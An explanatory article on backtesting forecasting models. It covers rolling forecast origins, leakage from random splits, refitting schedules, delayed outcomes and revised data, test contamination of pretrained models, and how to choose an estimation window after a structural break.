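# Testing forecasting models at repeated dates: rolling evaluation, stability of accuracy, and parameter change

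## What is out-of-time evaluation, and why repeat it at several dates?

A forecasting model uses past data to predict something not yet known, such as tomorrow's rain, next quarter's inflation, or whether a borrower will repay a loan. In out-of-time evaluation, an analyst fits the model on data up to some date, has it forecast what came afterwards, and compares the forecasts with what happened. Rolling evaluation, which many practitioners call backtesting, repeats this at successive dates and gives the analyst a series of errors instead of a single score.

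The *forecast origin* is the date at which the model makes its forecast, and only information available by then may go into it. The *horizon* is the distance from the origin to the target. A shop that predicts its December sales from data up to September forecasts at a horizon of three months. With $t$ for the origin and $h$ for the horizon, the error is

$$e = y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h|t},$$

the outcome minus the forecast. A *loss* turns that error into a score in which lower is better. The usual choices are the absolute error $|e|$ and the squared error $e^2$. They can disagree about which of two models is better, because squaring gives large misses much more weight.

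A model's loss depends on which data the analyst computes it on. *In-sample* loss uses the data the model was fitted to, and it nearly always makes the model look too accurate, because part of what a model fits is noise that will not recur. *Out-of-sample* loss uses data that the analyst held back, which may come from the same period. *Out-of-time* loss uses data from a later period. Usage varies, and Jack Rutner, in a paper for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, uses "out-of-sample" for a test on a later period. The term "out-of-time" makes clear that the test data come later.

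Results can differ widely between in-sample tests, tests on held-out loans from the same date, and tests on later loans. *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk* (Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brazil's central bank, uses data on about 200,000 small-business loans a month. For six banks at eight dates each, it compares a model fitted only on the bank's own loans with one fitted on loans from the whole financial system, scoring both by the correlation between predicted and actual default. The bank's own model did better in 46 of the 48 comparisons in-sample, in 42 on held-out loans from the same date, and in 26 on loans from twelve months later. The same-date test therefore revealed only a small part of the decline in the model's advantage.

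### Why a random split flatters a model

Machine learning practitioners usually shuffle the records and hold back a random share for testing. If the records have dates, the training set then contains some that are later than the test records. A model trained on data from February and April only has to fill in March, whereas a real forecaster in early March has no April data. The split has to match the prediction task that the model is meant for, as *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for catching such errors, points out.

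*RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used daily records from 35 weather stations in Bangladesh to train a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose votes are averaged) to predict whether the next day would be wet. One version used only the station and the date. It was scored by AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen wet day as more likely to be wet than a randomly chosen dry one. Guessing gives 0.5. This version scored 0.889 on a random split, but only 0.835 when it was trained on years up to 1999 and tested on 2005 to 2014. A simple lookup table of each station's long-run frequency of rain at that time of year scored higher, at 0.859.

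The model without any weather data did so well on the random split because it could learn that a particular date had been wet, which nobody knows the evening before. Rain usually falls on many stations at once, and a random split leaves about 80% of the other stations' records for the target day in the training set.

Leaks of this sort can occur even when a model uses no information from the future. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) concerns models that predict how long lines of software survive before someone deletes them, using only facts known when the line was written. Their concordance, roughly the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, was 0.83 when the analysts split the lines by file and 0.72 when they tested forward in time. Lines tend to be added and deleted together. Of the lines written in one half-year and deleted within twelve months, 44% were deleted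 in just 100 events. A split by file puts such related lines in both the training and test sets. Splitting by the batch of changes that added the lines lowered concordance to about 0.75, so most of the inflation came from the lines' shared origins and little came from mixing time periods.

A random split does not always do much damage. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared random splits with tests in time order on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, after equalising the amount of training data. The random split raised AUC by 0.023 on average, and raised it at all in only 57% of the datasets. The difference was close to zero on 92 currency datasets, which served as a control because Roth expected no exploitable pattern in time. A random split does little harm where nothing drifts, but an analyst finds out whether anything drifts by running the test in time order.

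### Why one test date misleads

A single out-of-time test removes the leak but leaves another problem. Suppose two models each forecast one year ahead from four successive origins, with these absolute errors:

| Year | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 |

Which model looks more accurate can depend on the test years and the error measure, even when every calculation is correct. In the last year alone, A's error is twice B's. Over the last two years, A's average error is 5 and B's is 4, and over the last three both average 4. Over all four years, A has the lower average error and is more accurate in three of the four, but its average squared error is 19, compared with 16 for B.

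Which model to use in year five depends on whether A's error of 8 was an accident. Assume that B's error stays at 4. If A's error returns to 2, A will be better by 2, but if it stays at 8, B will be better by 4. Let $p$ be the probability that A's error stays at 8. A's expected error is then $2(1-p) + 8p = 2 + 6p$, which is below 4 only if $p$ is less than one third. The last year's result alone is no help in estimating $p$, because we can't tell from it that 8 is unusual for A. We can tell that from all four years, but not whether the high error will last. Most methods for interpreting repeated tests, from a plot of the errors to formal tests for a change in accuracy, are attempts to determine whether an error like this 8 is an accident or the start of a change.

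Results on real data can also vary by date. Among the Brazilian banks, the model fitted on the bank's own loans lost the out-of-time comparison at five of eight dates for one bank and at three of eight for another, so the result of a single test at either bank would have depended on the date chosen. At a third bank, the same kind of model won at all eight dates, which is a much better reason to rely on it than a single win.

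### Accident or change

A model can forecast badly in a given year for several reasons, which call for different responses. One is a sudden change, which economists call a structural break. A new tax or a redesigned product moves the series to a different level or alters how it responds to its causes, and the errors stay high until someone refits or replaces the model. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) note in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* that this idea overlaps considerably with what machine-learning researchers call sudden concept drift.

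Change can also be gradual. Customers' habits shift a little each year, or a sensor slowly wears out, and the errors grow over time. A's errors would then more likely be 2, 3, 5, 8 than 2, 2, 2, 8. Other changes recur, either on schedule, like seasons, or at irregular intervals, like recessions. A model that failed in the last recession may do well for years and then fail in the same way in the next one. An outlier is a one-off event, such as a strike that closes a port for a month, after which conditions return to normal. Refitting a model in response to an outlier can make it worse, because the unusual observation distorts the fitted values.

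When the error of 8 first appears, a sudden break and an outlier look the same. Only forecasts from later origins can distinguish them, because the next error returns to its usual size after an outlier but not after a break. Waiting therefore helps, but in the meantime someone has to rely on forecasts that may be poor.

A forecasting model becomes less accurate when the relations it treats as fixed change, not merely when the series moves. For example, sales that grow by 3% a year and peak every December have a constantly changing average, but a model with a trend and a seasonal pattern can forecast them with the same parameters throughout.

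### Stable forecasts and stable accuracy

People who ask for a "stable" model may want stable forecasts or stable accuracy. A *stable forecast* changes little when the analyst moves the forecast origin. For example, the prediction for December is much the same whether it is made in August or September. *Stable accuracy* means that the loss stays at about the same level from one test date to the next. A model that always predicts 100 has perfectly stable forecasts, but its accuracy falls sharply when the series moves to 150. A model that revises its December forecast heavily every month may still be off by about the same amount each year.

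*Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) measures forecast quality and stability separately. It uses monthly series from the M4 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods, and makes forecasts from 13 successive origins. It measures quality by comparing each forecast with the outcome. It measures stability by the distance between forecasts of the same month from neighbouring origins, without using the outcome. A company that plans staff or stock around a forecast has good reason to care how much the forecast is revised, but small revisions are not evidence that the model still works.

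The ranking of the models can also be unstable. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) uses "rank stability" to describe how much a ranking of methods changes when one repeats the same evaluation on similar datasets or in other time frames. For example, models A and B keep their order for three years and swap places in the fourth.

### Where the practice comes from

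Much of the vocabulary goes back to Tashman's (2000) review, *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*. Researchers had debated at length which series and error measures to use, but Tashman found that they had not formally analysed how to run the tests, which made studies hard to replicate or compare. The review compared fixed origins with rolling ones, and single test periods with multiple ones. For individual series, it recommended using rolling origins and several test periods, and re-estimating the model's coefficients as the origin moved. Hewamalage and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often call the rolling procedure time series cross-validation or prequential evaluation.

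Two decades after this advice, the M5 competition, which compared hundreds of methods for forecasting retail sales, still evaluated them from a single forecast origin. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) lists this as a drawback because one time window may not represent the whole series.

Credit scoring needs out-of-time tests because a lender builds a scorecard on past borrowers and applies it to later ones, in a different economy and often with a different mix of customers. Stein's *Benchmarking default prediction models* therefore sets out a way to validate default models that still works when both the period and the sample of firms change. The Basel Framework, the international capital standards for banks published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), requires a bank that uses statistical models in its internal ratings to have a validation process that includes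 "out-of-time and out-of-sample performance tests". The bank must also regularly monitor the models' performance and stability.

American guidance is softer. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. The new guidance lists out-of-time testing among the activities that model testing may include. It also describes *outcomes analysis*, which compares a model's output with what happened and includes back-testing. This kind of validation can reveal that performance has deteriorated over time. Under the guidance, a model may warrant adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment if its errors persistently fall outside the bank's own thresholds.

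The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. However, a footnote says that unsafe practices or breaches of law resulting from poor management of model risk may still lead to action. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI. It also does not specify how many dates a bank should test at, or how much deterioration is too much.

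## How is a rolling evaluation set up?

The core of a rolling evaluation is a loop. As *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a comparison of models for retail sales, describes it, the analyst fits the model on the data so far, forecasts the next few periods, shifts the origin forward by a fixed step, and starts again. A version that also keeps the records needed for later analysis has seven steps:

1. Choose the origins, the horizons, the training window and the loss before looking at any results.
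2. At the first origin, rebuild the information a forecaster would have had that day. This excludes later data, later corrections to old data, and outcomes nobody knew yet.
3. Fit the model on the training window. Scaling the data, filling gaps, choosing inputs and tuning settings all count as fitting, so they may use only the same information.
4. Forecast every horizon of interest.
5. Store each forecast with its origin and target date, and store the fitted parameters too.
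6. Score the forecasts against the outcomes, and score a simple benchmark on the same targets.
7. Move to the next origin and return to step 2.

An average loss is enough to rank models, but testing whether accuracy or the parameters changed requires the full series from step 5.

The benchmark in step 6 matters because a complicated model can look good without having learnt anything. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk, a series whose changes are pure noise, so the best forecast is the last value. In a rolling evaluation, this no-change forecast had a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. Without the no-change forecast in the comparison, the neural network would have ranked first.

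### The training window and refitting

A moving window drops its oldest month whenever it adds a new one, while an expanding window keeps every month. Keeping all the data makes the origins harder to compare, because models at later origins are fitted to more data. For example, if a model estimates an average from independent monthly observations, growing the window from 60 to 117 months cuts the standard error of that estimate by 28%, even if the process being forecast has not changed. A moving window keeps the amount of data constant but discards old data that may still be useful. Its best length depends on how quickly old data go out of date.

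*Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026), a study of South African weather stations, is an extreme case of an expanding window. It has five origins in 1,818 days of data, and the model trains on 80 days at the first and 1,447 at the last. If its errors fell over time, we couldn't tell whether the wind had become easier to predict or the model had benefited from 18 times as much data. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) also uses expanding windows, with 12 training periods that each precede a 12-week test block. All preprocessing and tuning use data from before each block, as step 3 requires.

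The analyst also has to decide whether to refit the model at each origin or freeze its parameters. Even a model with frozen parameters can take in new data. Simple exponential smoothing, for example, forecasts from a running level $\ell$ that moves part of the way towards each new observation:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1}).$$

In simple exponential smoothing, if the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the level is 100, a month with sales of 110 raises the level to 103. The analyst can leave $\alpha$ unchanged for years while updating the level every month. A description of a backtest should state separately when the parameters change and when the inputs change.

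Freezing the model's parameters saves computing time and is the right choice for testing how a deployed model's accuracy changes over time without refitting. Refitting at every forecast origin imitates a forecaster who keeps the model up to date, and also produces the series of fitted parameters needed to test for parameter change.

Models can be harder to compare when they are refitted on different schedules. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, compared 24 forecasting set-ups on 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, from 48 weekly origins. Neupane refitted the classical statistical models and the tree-based models at every fourth origin, so their parameters were never more than three weeks old. Neupane trained some neural networks on these data, but only once, before the test period, so their parameters were at least 47 weeks old by the last origin.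 These networks did no better on average than exponential smoothing, but that result reflects the refitting schedules as well as the kinds of model.

Refitting can change which model is more accurate. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) forecasts PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, at one station in Elche, Spain. When trained once, XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was more accurate than the no-change forecast at every horizon from one to seven days. Under monthly rolling origins, SARIMA, a classical seasonal model, was more accurate than XGBoost at every horizon.

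Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, checked whether the protocol changes which model wins elsewhere, using 425 European and 365 US stations. They compared the no-change forecast, SARIMA and XGBoost under two protocols, one that fitted each model once and one that refitted it every month. Under both, the models forecast from the start of each month over the last two years of data and were scored on the same days. At 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the US ones, the best model differed between the protocols on at least four of the seven horizons. With nine models, these shares rose to 60.2% and 67.4%.

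The age of the training data explains little of the disagreement between the two rankings. The single fit normally used data that ended a median of 637 days before the European test period. When Monahan and da Silva extended its training data up to the start of the test, the average disagreement fell only from 0.801 to 0.773, on a scale where 0 means identical and 2 means fully reversed.

Most of these reversals probably involve models that are about equally good, so they are less worrying than they sound. The models differed significantly in accuracy at only 83 of the 425 European stations, and the rankings were more stable at those 83. At Elche, where the original reversal occurred, Monahan and da Silva found that the same model won under both protocols in their own version of the test.

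Moving the monthly refitting date, which few papers report, by 15 days changed the winner at 4.9% of European stations and 6.3% of US ones. In Europe, the disagreement between the rankings was 0.230 when the scored days stayed the same, and 0.721 in an earlier version of the check where the scored days moved as well. Anyone comparing two models or two refitting schedules should therefore score them on identical targets.

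### The step and the horizon: a worked example

Take 120 months of data, a moving window of 60 months and a horizon of three months. The first origin is the end of month 60, and the last is the end of month 117, because three months of outcomes must follow it. With $T$ months of data, a window of $W$, a maximum horizon of $H$ and a step of $s$, the number of origins is

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{T - W - H}{s} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

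where the brackets mean rounding down. A step of three months gives $57/3 + 1 = 20$ origins. Each produces three forecasts, for one, two and three months ahead, so there are 60 in all.

| Design | First origin | Origins | Forecasts | Months shared by adjacent windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 3 | Month 60 | 20 | 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Step of 1 | Month 60 | 58 | 174 | 59 of 60 |
| Step of 3, outcomes known 12 months late | Month 72 | 16 | 48 | 57 of 60 |

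The 20 origins are far from independent experiments, because adjacent training windows share 57 of their 60 months and even the first and last windows share three. This overlap means that the fitted parameters will change slowly from one origin to the next, however the series behaves.

A step of one month nearly triples the number of forecasts, but there are still only 60 months of outcomes to score them against. Of those months, 56 get three forecasts each, from different origins. The extra forecasts show how accuracy changes with the horizon for the same target month, and they can help date a change more precisely. However, they require 58 fits instead of 20, and errors that share outcomes are correlated, so the extra forecasts add much less information than the same number of independent ones would.

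The longer, three-month step also tests each forecast horizon on only four calendar months. If month 1 is a January, the origins always fall at the end of December, March, June and September. Every one-month-ahead forecast is then for January, April, July or October, and every two-month-ahead forecast is for February, May, August or November. If January is unusually hard to predict, the model will look worse at one month ahead than it really is. A step of one month avoids this, as does any other step that doesn't keep landing on the same few calendar months.

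Neupane's design has the same feature. All 48 origins fall on a Sunday, so every day-ahead forecast is for a Monday. The day-ahead scores therefore leave out Fridays, the main day of the weekend, when these homes use about 6% more electricity than average. The 30-day scores cover the whole week. With a 30-day horizon, each model produces 48 origins × 30 days × 38 homes = 54,720 forecasts, but there are only 13,642 combinations of home and day, so each outcome is used about four times.

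The horizon should match the decision that depends on the forecast, because the best model at one horizon may not be the best at another. In Neupane's results, the pretrained model Chronos-2 was the most accurate one day ahead, with an error about 25% below that of repeating the previous week's values. At 30 days, two combinations of several models were the most accurate. A single average over all horizons would have hidden this difference. A longer horizon also leaves fewer possible origins, since the last one must be at least one horizon before the end of the data.

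The test dates need to cover the conditions the model will face. *The cost of ensembling* uses a full year for testing, so that variation within the year doesn't distort the result. The wind-speed study's five origins are 427 days apart, so each falls about two months later in the calendar than the one before. This spreads them over the seasons, but each test period lasts only ten days, and the evaluation covers 50 of the 1,818 days. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) lists the size of the test set as a design choice, alongside the horizon, the step and the type of window.

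### Outcomes that arrive late

Some outcomes take a long time to become known. A lender predicting default within a year must wait a year to learn which borrowers defaulted. At each origin, the outcomes of loans made in the previous 12 months are still unknown, so the training data must end 12 months earlier. In the 120-month example, this gap moves the first origin to month 72 and leaves 16 origins. The forecasts may be worse because the model learns from older loans, but a real lender would have the same limitation.

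Ignoring the gap causes a leak that is easy to miss, because the test records still come later than the training records. Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker (2024), in *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)*, describe this leak in models that predict in ninth grade, the first year of American high school, whether a student will graduate. Suppose an analyst trains a model on the ninth graders of 2015 and tests it on those of 2016. The 2015 group graduated in 2018, so nobody could have fitted this model in 2016. If graduation rules changed in 2018, the training outcomes would already reflect the new rules, as would the test outcomes a year later, so the model would appear to have predicted the change.

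Esbenshade and colleagues therefore require the test students to enter ninth grade after the last training outcome is known. A model trained on the 2015 group is tested on the 2019 group, and the rolling version repeats this with later pairs of years. Testing a forecast with a four-year delay this way takes eight years of data for even one test, and a forecast made in first grade would take 24.

In this case, the models stayed accurate over time. The data cover about 740,000 students from 76 school districts. A random forest trained on the 2006 group had an AUC of 0.85 on held-out students from the same year and 0.84 on the 2020 group, while the AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.86 to 0.78. When Esbenshade and colleagues examined four districts separately, accuracy fell quickly in one of them, so stable accuracy in the pooled data did not guarantee stable accuracy in every district.

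### Revised data

Governments often correct economic figures after publishing them. The employment figure for January may have one value in February, another in March and a third after an annual revision. An analyst who downloads the series today gets the latest values, which a forecaster in February did not have. A *vintage* is the dataset as it stood on a given date. Archives such as ALFRED, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, preserve old vintages so that analysts can test models on the data forecasters had at the time.

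In *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, Ahmed (2026) sets out how to handle data that are later revised. For each forecast origin, the analyst uses the values for past months that were current on that day. Each training example must likewise keep the inputs as they stood at its own earlier date. The analyst also has to choose which version of the outcome to forecast. Someone trading on the day of publication cares about the first figure, while a policymaker may care more about the revised one. Because another revision can always follow, there is no obvious "final" value, so Ahmed defines the revised target as the value in force a fixed number of days after first publication, 180 by default.

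Revised inputs can make a model look either better or worse than it really is. Ahmed tested this on simulated data, with 48 forecasts per target, by giving a simple model later revisions of the past values. When the target was the revised figure, the average absolute error fell from 0.748 to 0.671, though this difference was within the range of chance. When the target was the first published figure, the error rose from 0.979 to 1.173. In the simulation, errors in the first figures tend to persist from month to month, so unrevised past values help to predict the next first figure, and revising them removes that information. These results don't measure how large the effect is for real statistics.

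### Settings tuned on the test dates

Even if a model uses only past data at every origin, its measured accuracy will tend to be too high if the analyst runs several versions through the whole rolling evaluation and reports the best. Suppose nine versions are equally good and their measured losses differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the best of the nine will look about 1.5 standard deviations of that noise better than it is.

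In *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification*, Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) forecast the volatility of five American stocks and funds. They used the first 60% of the data as the initial window and refitted the models every six observations, for roughly 310 fits per asset. For each type of neural network and each asset, they ran nine designs with three random starting points and chose the design with the lowest average error over the evaluation period itself. They disclose this and call the results "selected" performance.

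The chosen network had an average squared error of 0.265, against 0.305 for a simple statistical model with a fixed design. Part of that gap may come from the selection, because the network had nine chances and the statistical model had only one. A hybrid, in which a network is used to correct the statistical model's errors, had the same nine chances but did worse than the statistical model alone, with an error of 0.359. This finding is safer because the selection favoured the hybrid and so can't explain its higher error.

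Analysts usually tune models on a separate period before the first test origin. Neupane used the 180 days before the test year for tuning and decided which models to combine before seeing any test results. Analysts can also retune at every origin using only the data available then, which imitates practice more closely but takes much more computing.

### Pretrained models that may have seen the test period

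Since about 2023, developers have trained large neural networks on huge collections of time series so that the networks can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. Hiding the data after each origin is not enough to test these models fairly, because a network released in 2026 may have been trained on data covering the months it has to forecast in a backtest with a 2019 origin.

Overlap between training and evaluation data is common. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a count by Meyer and colleagues (2025) of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any of the models' training data. According to the same work, an overlap of 0.1% can move the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

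In one of several tests of Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, Ebrahim and colleagues ran an ordinary rolling evaluation on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, with up to three origins 12 months apart. They measured error as a ratio to the average error of a naive forecast on past data. TimesFM-3 scored 0.914 and an automatic version of ARIMA, a standard classical model, scored 0.923, with no detectable difference between them. However, they could not rule out that TimesFM-3 had been trained on these series.

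They then forecast 101 American macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the end of TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data in November 2023. ARIMA scored 0.540 and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607, again without a significant difference. This is better evidence about TimesFM-3 on unseen data, but Google released the model two months after the test period ended, so the test is free of training data only if the documentation is complete. The test also uses a single forecast origin, December 2024. The figures come from the August 2026 vintage, so the inputs may include revisions made after December 2024, though every model received the same ones.

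Simulated series also avoid this problem, because no model can have seen them before they were generated. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 of them. But the relative accuracy of TimesFM-3 and ARIMA on a given M4 series was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with their relative accuracy on the simulated series most similar to it. The cleanest test is to freeze the model now and score its forecasts as the outcomes arrive, but a monthly evaluation with 20 quarterly origins takes five years.

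### Do several origins predict future error better than one?

A rolling evaluation takes more work than holding out the last part of the data once, and it uses less data for training than *cross-validation*. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the records into, say, ten groups and tests on each group after training on the other nine, whatever their dates. Does a rolling evaluation estimate the size of future errors better than these two methods?

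Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 methods of estimating a forecasting model's future error. They used 62 real series, mostly hourly or daily, and three kinds of simulated series. For each real series, they applied every method to the first 70% of the data. They then refitted the model on all of that 70%, measured its actual error on the remaining 30%, and checked which estimate was closest.

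On the real series, the best method on average was a repeated holdout, which picks ten origins at random and at each one trains on a stretch of 60% of the data and tests on the next 10%. A single holdout at the end came close behind. Designs that cut the data into ten consecutive blocks and rolled through them did less well. A likely reason is that they start by training on only one block, so their results include errors from models trained on very little data. In the 120-month example, the minimum window of 60 months prevents this.

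The ranking depended on whether the series were *stationary*, meaning that their average, their variance and the correlations between neighbouring values stay the same over time. On the 31 stationary series, ordinary cross-validation did best and repeated holdout second best. On the other 31, the two holdout methods did best and cross-validation was among the worst. Cross-validation generally underestimated the error, while the methods that preserve time order overestimated it. Each series had only one "actual" error, measured on one final stretch, so these findings are about averages over many series.

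Cross-validation is valid for time series under certain conditions. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič summarise a simulation study by Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), who generated 1,000 stationary series of 200 values from each of three processes. Cross-validation consistently gave more accurate estimates than a test on later data, provided that the model was correctly specified. A correctly specified model has the right form and captures all the dependence between past and future values, leaving only unpredictable noise. Records from after the test date then help to estimate the parameters but contain no information about the noise on that date. The condition fails if the model's errors are still correlated over time.

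That study compared cross-validation with a single holdout, which is easy to improve on. When Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič repeated the simulations with more methods, cross-validation again did better than the single holdout, but in one of the three processes, the repeated holdout and the rolling blocks both did better than cross-validation. Like any random split, cross-validation would also hide a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes halfway through the data, because it trains models on data from both sides of the change.

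The newest comparison concerns *global* models, in which one network learns from many series at once. With these models, the analyst can hold out whole series as well as later dates. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, tested both approaches with ten types of network on 11 datasets containing 5,776 series. In the first approach, they trained on the past of all the available series and tested on their future. In the second, which had six variants, they trained on the past of some series and tested on the future of others. To imitate a business that keeps adding products, they kept 30% of the series out of training until the final test.

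Splitting by time alone gave the closest estimates of future error. The average gap between estimated and actual error was 0.109, against 0.120 to 0.141 for the six variants that held out series. But splitting by time was worse for choosing a model, as the networks it selected had an average final error of 0.883, compared with 0.857 to 0.877 for the other variants. The differences are small, and no method was good at finding the best network. Splitting by time found it in 9 of 33 attempts, and the other variants found it in 5 to 12. When all the series were available for training, splitting by time gave both the closest error estimates and the most accurate selected models.

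These results are about what to hold out, not how many forecast origins to use. A retailer that keeps opening new shops has reason to hold out whole shops as well as later dates when choosing a model, while one with a fixed set of shops can split by date alone.

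## How much past data should the model be fitted on?

The 60-month window in the worked example was arbitrary. A longer window averages out more noise, but if the series has changed, the oldest months in the window come from conditions that no longer hold. This trade-off is easiest to work out for a series that varies randomly around a mean that has shifted once.

### One shift in the mean

Suppose the mean rose by $d$, and $n$ observations have arrived since. The noise around the mean is independent across observations and has variance $s^2$. Plenty of observations from before the shift are also available. The analyst forecasts the next value with the average of the last $N$ observations, where $N$ is at least $n$.

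Of these observations, $N-n$ come from before the shift, and each is too low by $d$ on average. This gives the whole average a bias of $d(N-n)/N$, or $d(1-n/N)$. Its variance is $s^2/N$. The expected squared error in estimating the current mean is the squared bias plus the variance:

$$E(N) = d^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}.$$

A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second. To find the minimum, write $u$ for $1/N$ and set the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero, which gives $2nd^2(1-nu) = s^2$. Solving for the window length gives

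$$N^* = \frac{n}{1 - s^2/(2nd^2)}.$$

This formula applies when $2nd^2$ exceeds $s^2$. Otherwise the error keeps falling as the window grows, and the analyst should keep all the data. With ten observations since the shift and $s = 1$, the results are:

| Shift $d$ | Best window | Error with best window | Error with last 10 | Error with last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
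| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.820 |

These are errors in estimating the mean. The next observation's own noise adds $s^2 = 1$ to the expected squared forecast error. The best window therefore lowers the forecast error only from 1.10 to 1.09 for a shift of 0.5, and to 1.06 for a shift of 0.25. Keeping far too much data can raise the error by much more. After a shift of 1, averaging the last 100 observations gives a forecast error of 1.82. If the mean had not shifted, using ten observations instead of 100 would have raised the error only from 1.01 to 1.10.

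Between a window of the last ten observations and one of the last 100, the longer is better when the shift is smaller than one third. This is also the standard error of the difference between the averages of the last ten observations and the 90 before them. So when the choice is close, the shift is too small to tell reliably from the data which window is better.

### When the date and size of the shift are unknown

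The same trade-off exists in regression models. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that fitting a model only on data from after a break, as is usually advised, does not always give the most accurate forecasts. Data from before the break are more useful when the coefficients changed little, when few observations have arrived since the break, and when the noise increased at the break, which makes the older observations more precise than the newer ones. The proof assumes that the model's inputs are independent of the noise at every date, which is often untrue in economics.

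A change in noise can also make old data less useful. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) describes how the volatility of several macroeconomic series fell sharply around the mid-1980s. For a forecaster in 1990, data from before the fall were noisier and therefore less useful, even where the average had not changed.

An analyst can estimate the date and size of the break and the amount of noise, then use these estimates to calculate the best window. Pesaran and Timmermann tested this method on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations, with 5,000 runs for each set-up. The method generally did slightly worse than discarding everything before the estimated break, because the estimates were too inaccurate. For example, when a small break occurred at observation 25 of 100, the estimated date averaged observation 16.

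For that small break, the most accurate methods fitted the same model on many windows, all ending at the forecast origin, and averaged the forecasts without estimating the break date. For larger breaks, which are easier to date, estimating the date first worked better. When there was no break, the full sample did best, and averaging without a break date raised squared error by 2 or 3%. The full sample was generally also best when only the size of the noise changed.

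### Weighting old data instead of discarding it

A window gives every observation inside it the same weight and every earlier one none. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the weights that minimise the expected squared forecast error. For one shift in the mean, all the observations after the shift get one weight and all those before it get a lower one. With $m$ observations from before the shift, the ratio is

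$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}}{w_{\text{old}}} = 1 + \frac{m\,d^2}{s^2}.$$

With 90 old observations, ten new ones and a shift of 0.5, each new observation gets 23.5 times the weight of an old one. The error in estimating the mean is then 0.072, compared with 0.090 for the best window.

Pesaran and colleagues compared several methods on this example, with 100 observations and a shift ten observations before the end. The table shows each method's expected squared forecast error as a share of the error from weighting all 100 observations equally.

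| Method | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 1$ | $d = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights | 0.884 | 0.600 | 0.258 |
| Best window | 0.899 | 0.603 | 0.259 |
| Only data after the shift | 0.907 | 0.604 | 0.259 |
| Average over many windows | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.704 |
| Exponential weights | 0.958 | 0.883 | 0.799 |

After a large shift, the optimal weights, the best window and only the new data all give almost the same accuracy. All three require the date of the shift, and the first two also require its size relative to the noise. The last two methods in the table need neither, but they are much less accurate after a large shift because they reduce the weight of old data gradually. When an analyst averages over windows, for example, the newest observation is in every window and the oldest is only in the longest.

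Exponential weights suit a different kind of change, in which the mean moves by a small random step every period. Each observation then gets a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the weight of the one after it. This is simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 1-\gamma$. In a long series, the best $\gamma$ satisfies

$$\delta = \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma}},$$

where $\delta$ is the standard deviation of the steps divided by that of the noise. The smoothing parameter of 0.3 in the earlier sales example is right if the typical monthly step is about 36% as large as the noise. The table uses $\gamma = 0.95$, which suits steps of about 5%.

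Pesaran and colleagues also derived weights for an analyst who suspects a single break but doesn't know when it happened. They treated all break dates as equally likely and averaged the optimal weights over them. In a long series, the resulting weights don't depend on the size of the break. Observation $t$ of $T$ gets a weight proportional to $-\ln(1 - t/T)$, except the last, whose weight is proportional to $\ln T$. With 100 observations, the last ten get about a third of the total weight.

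In simulations, these "robust" weights gave the best forecasts when the break was small relative to the noise. Pesaran and colleagues then forecast GDP in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly. The robust weights gave the largest improvement over equal weights, and the improvement was statistically significant.

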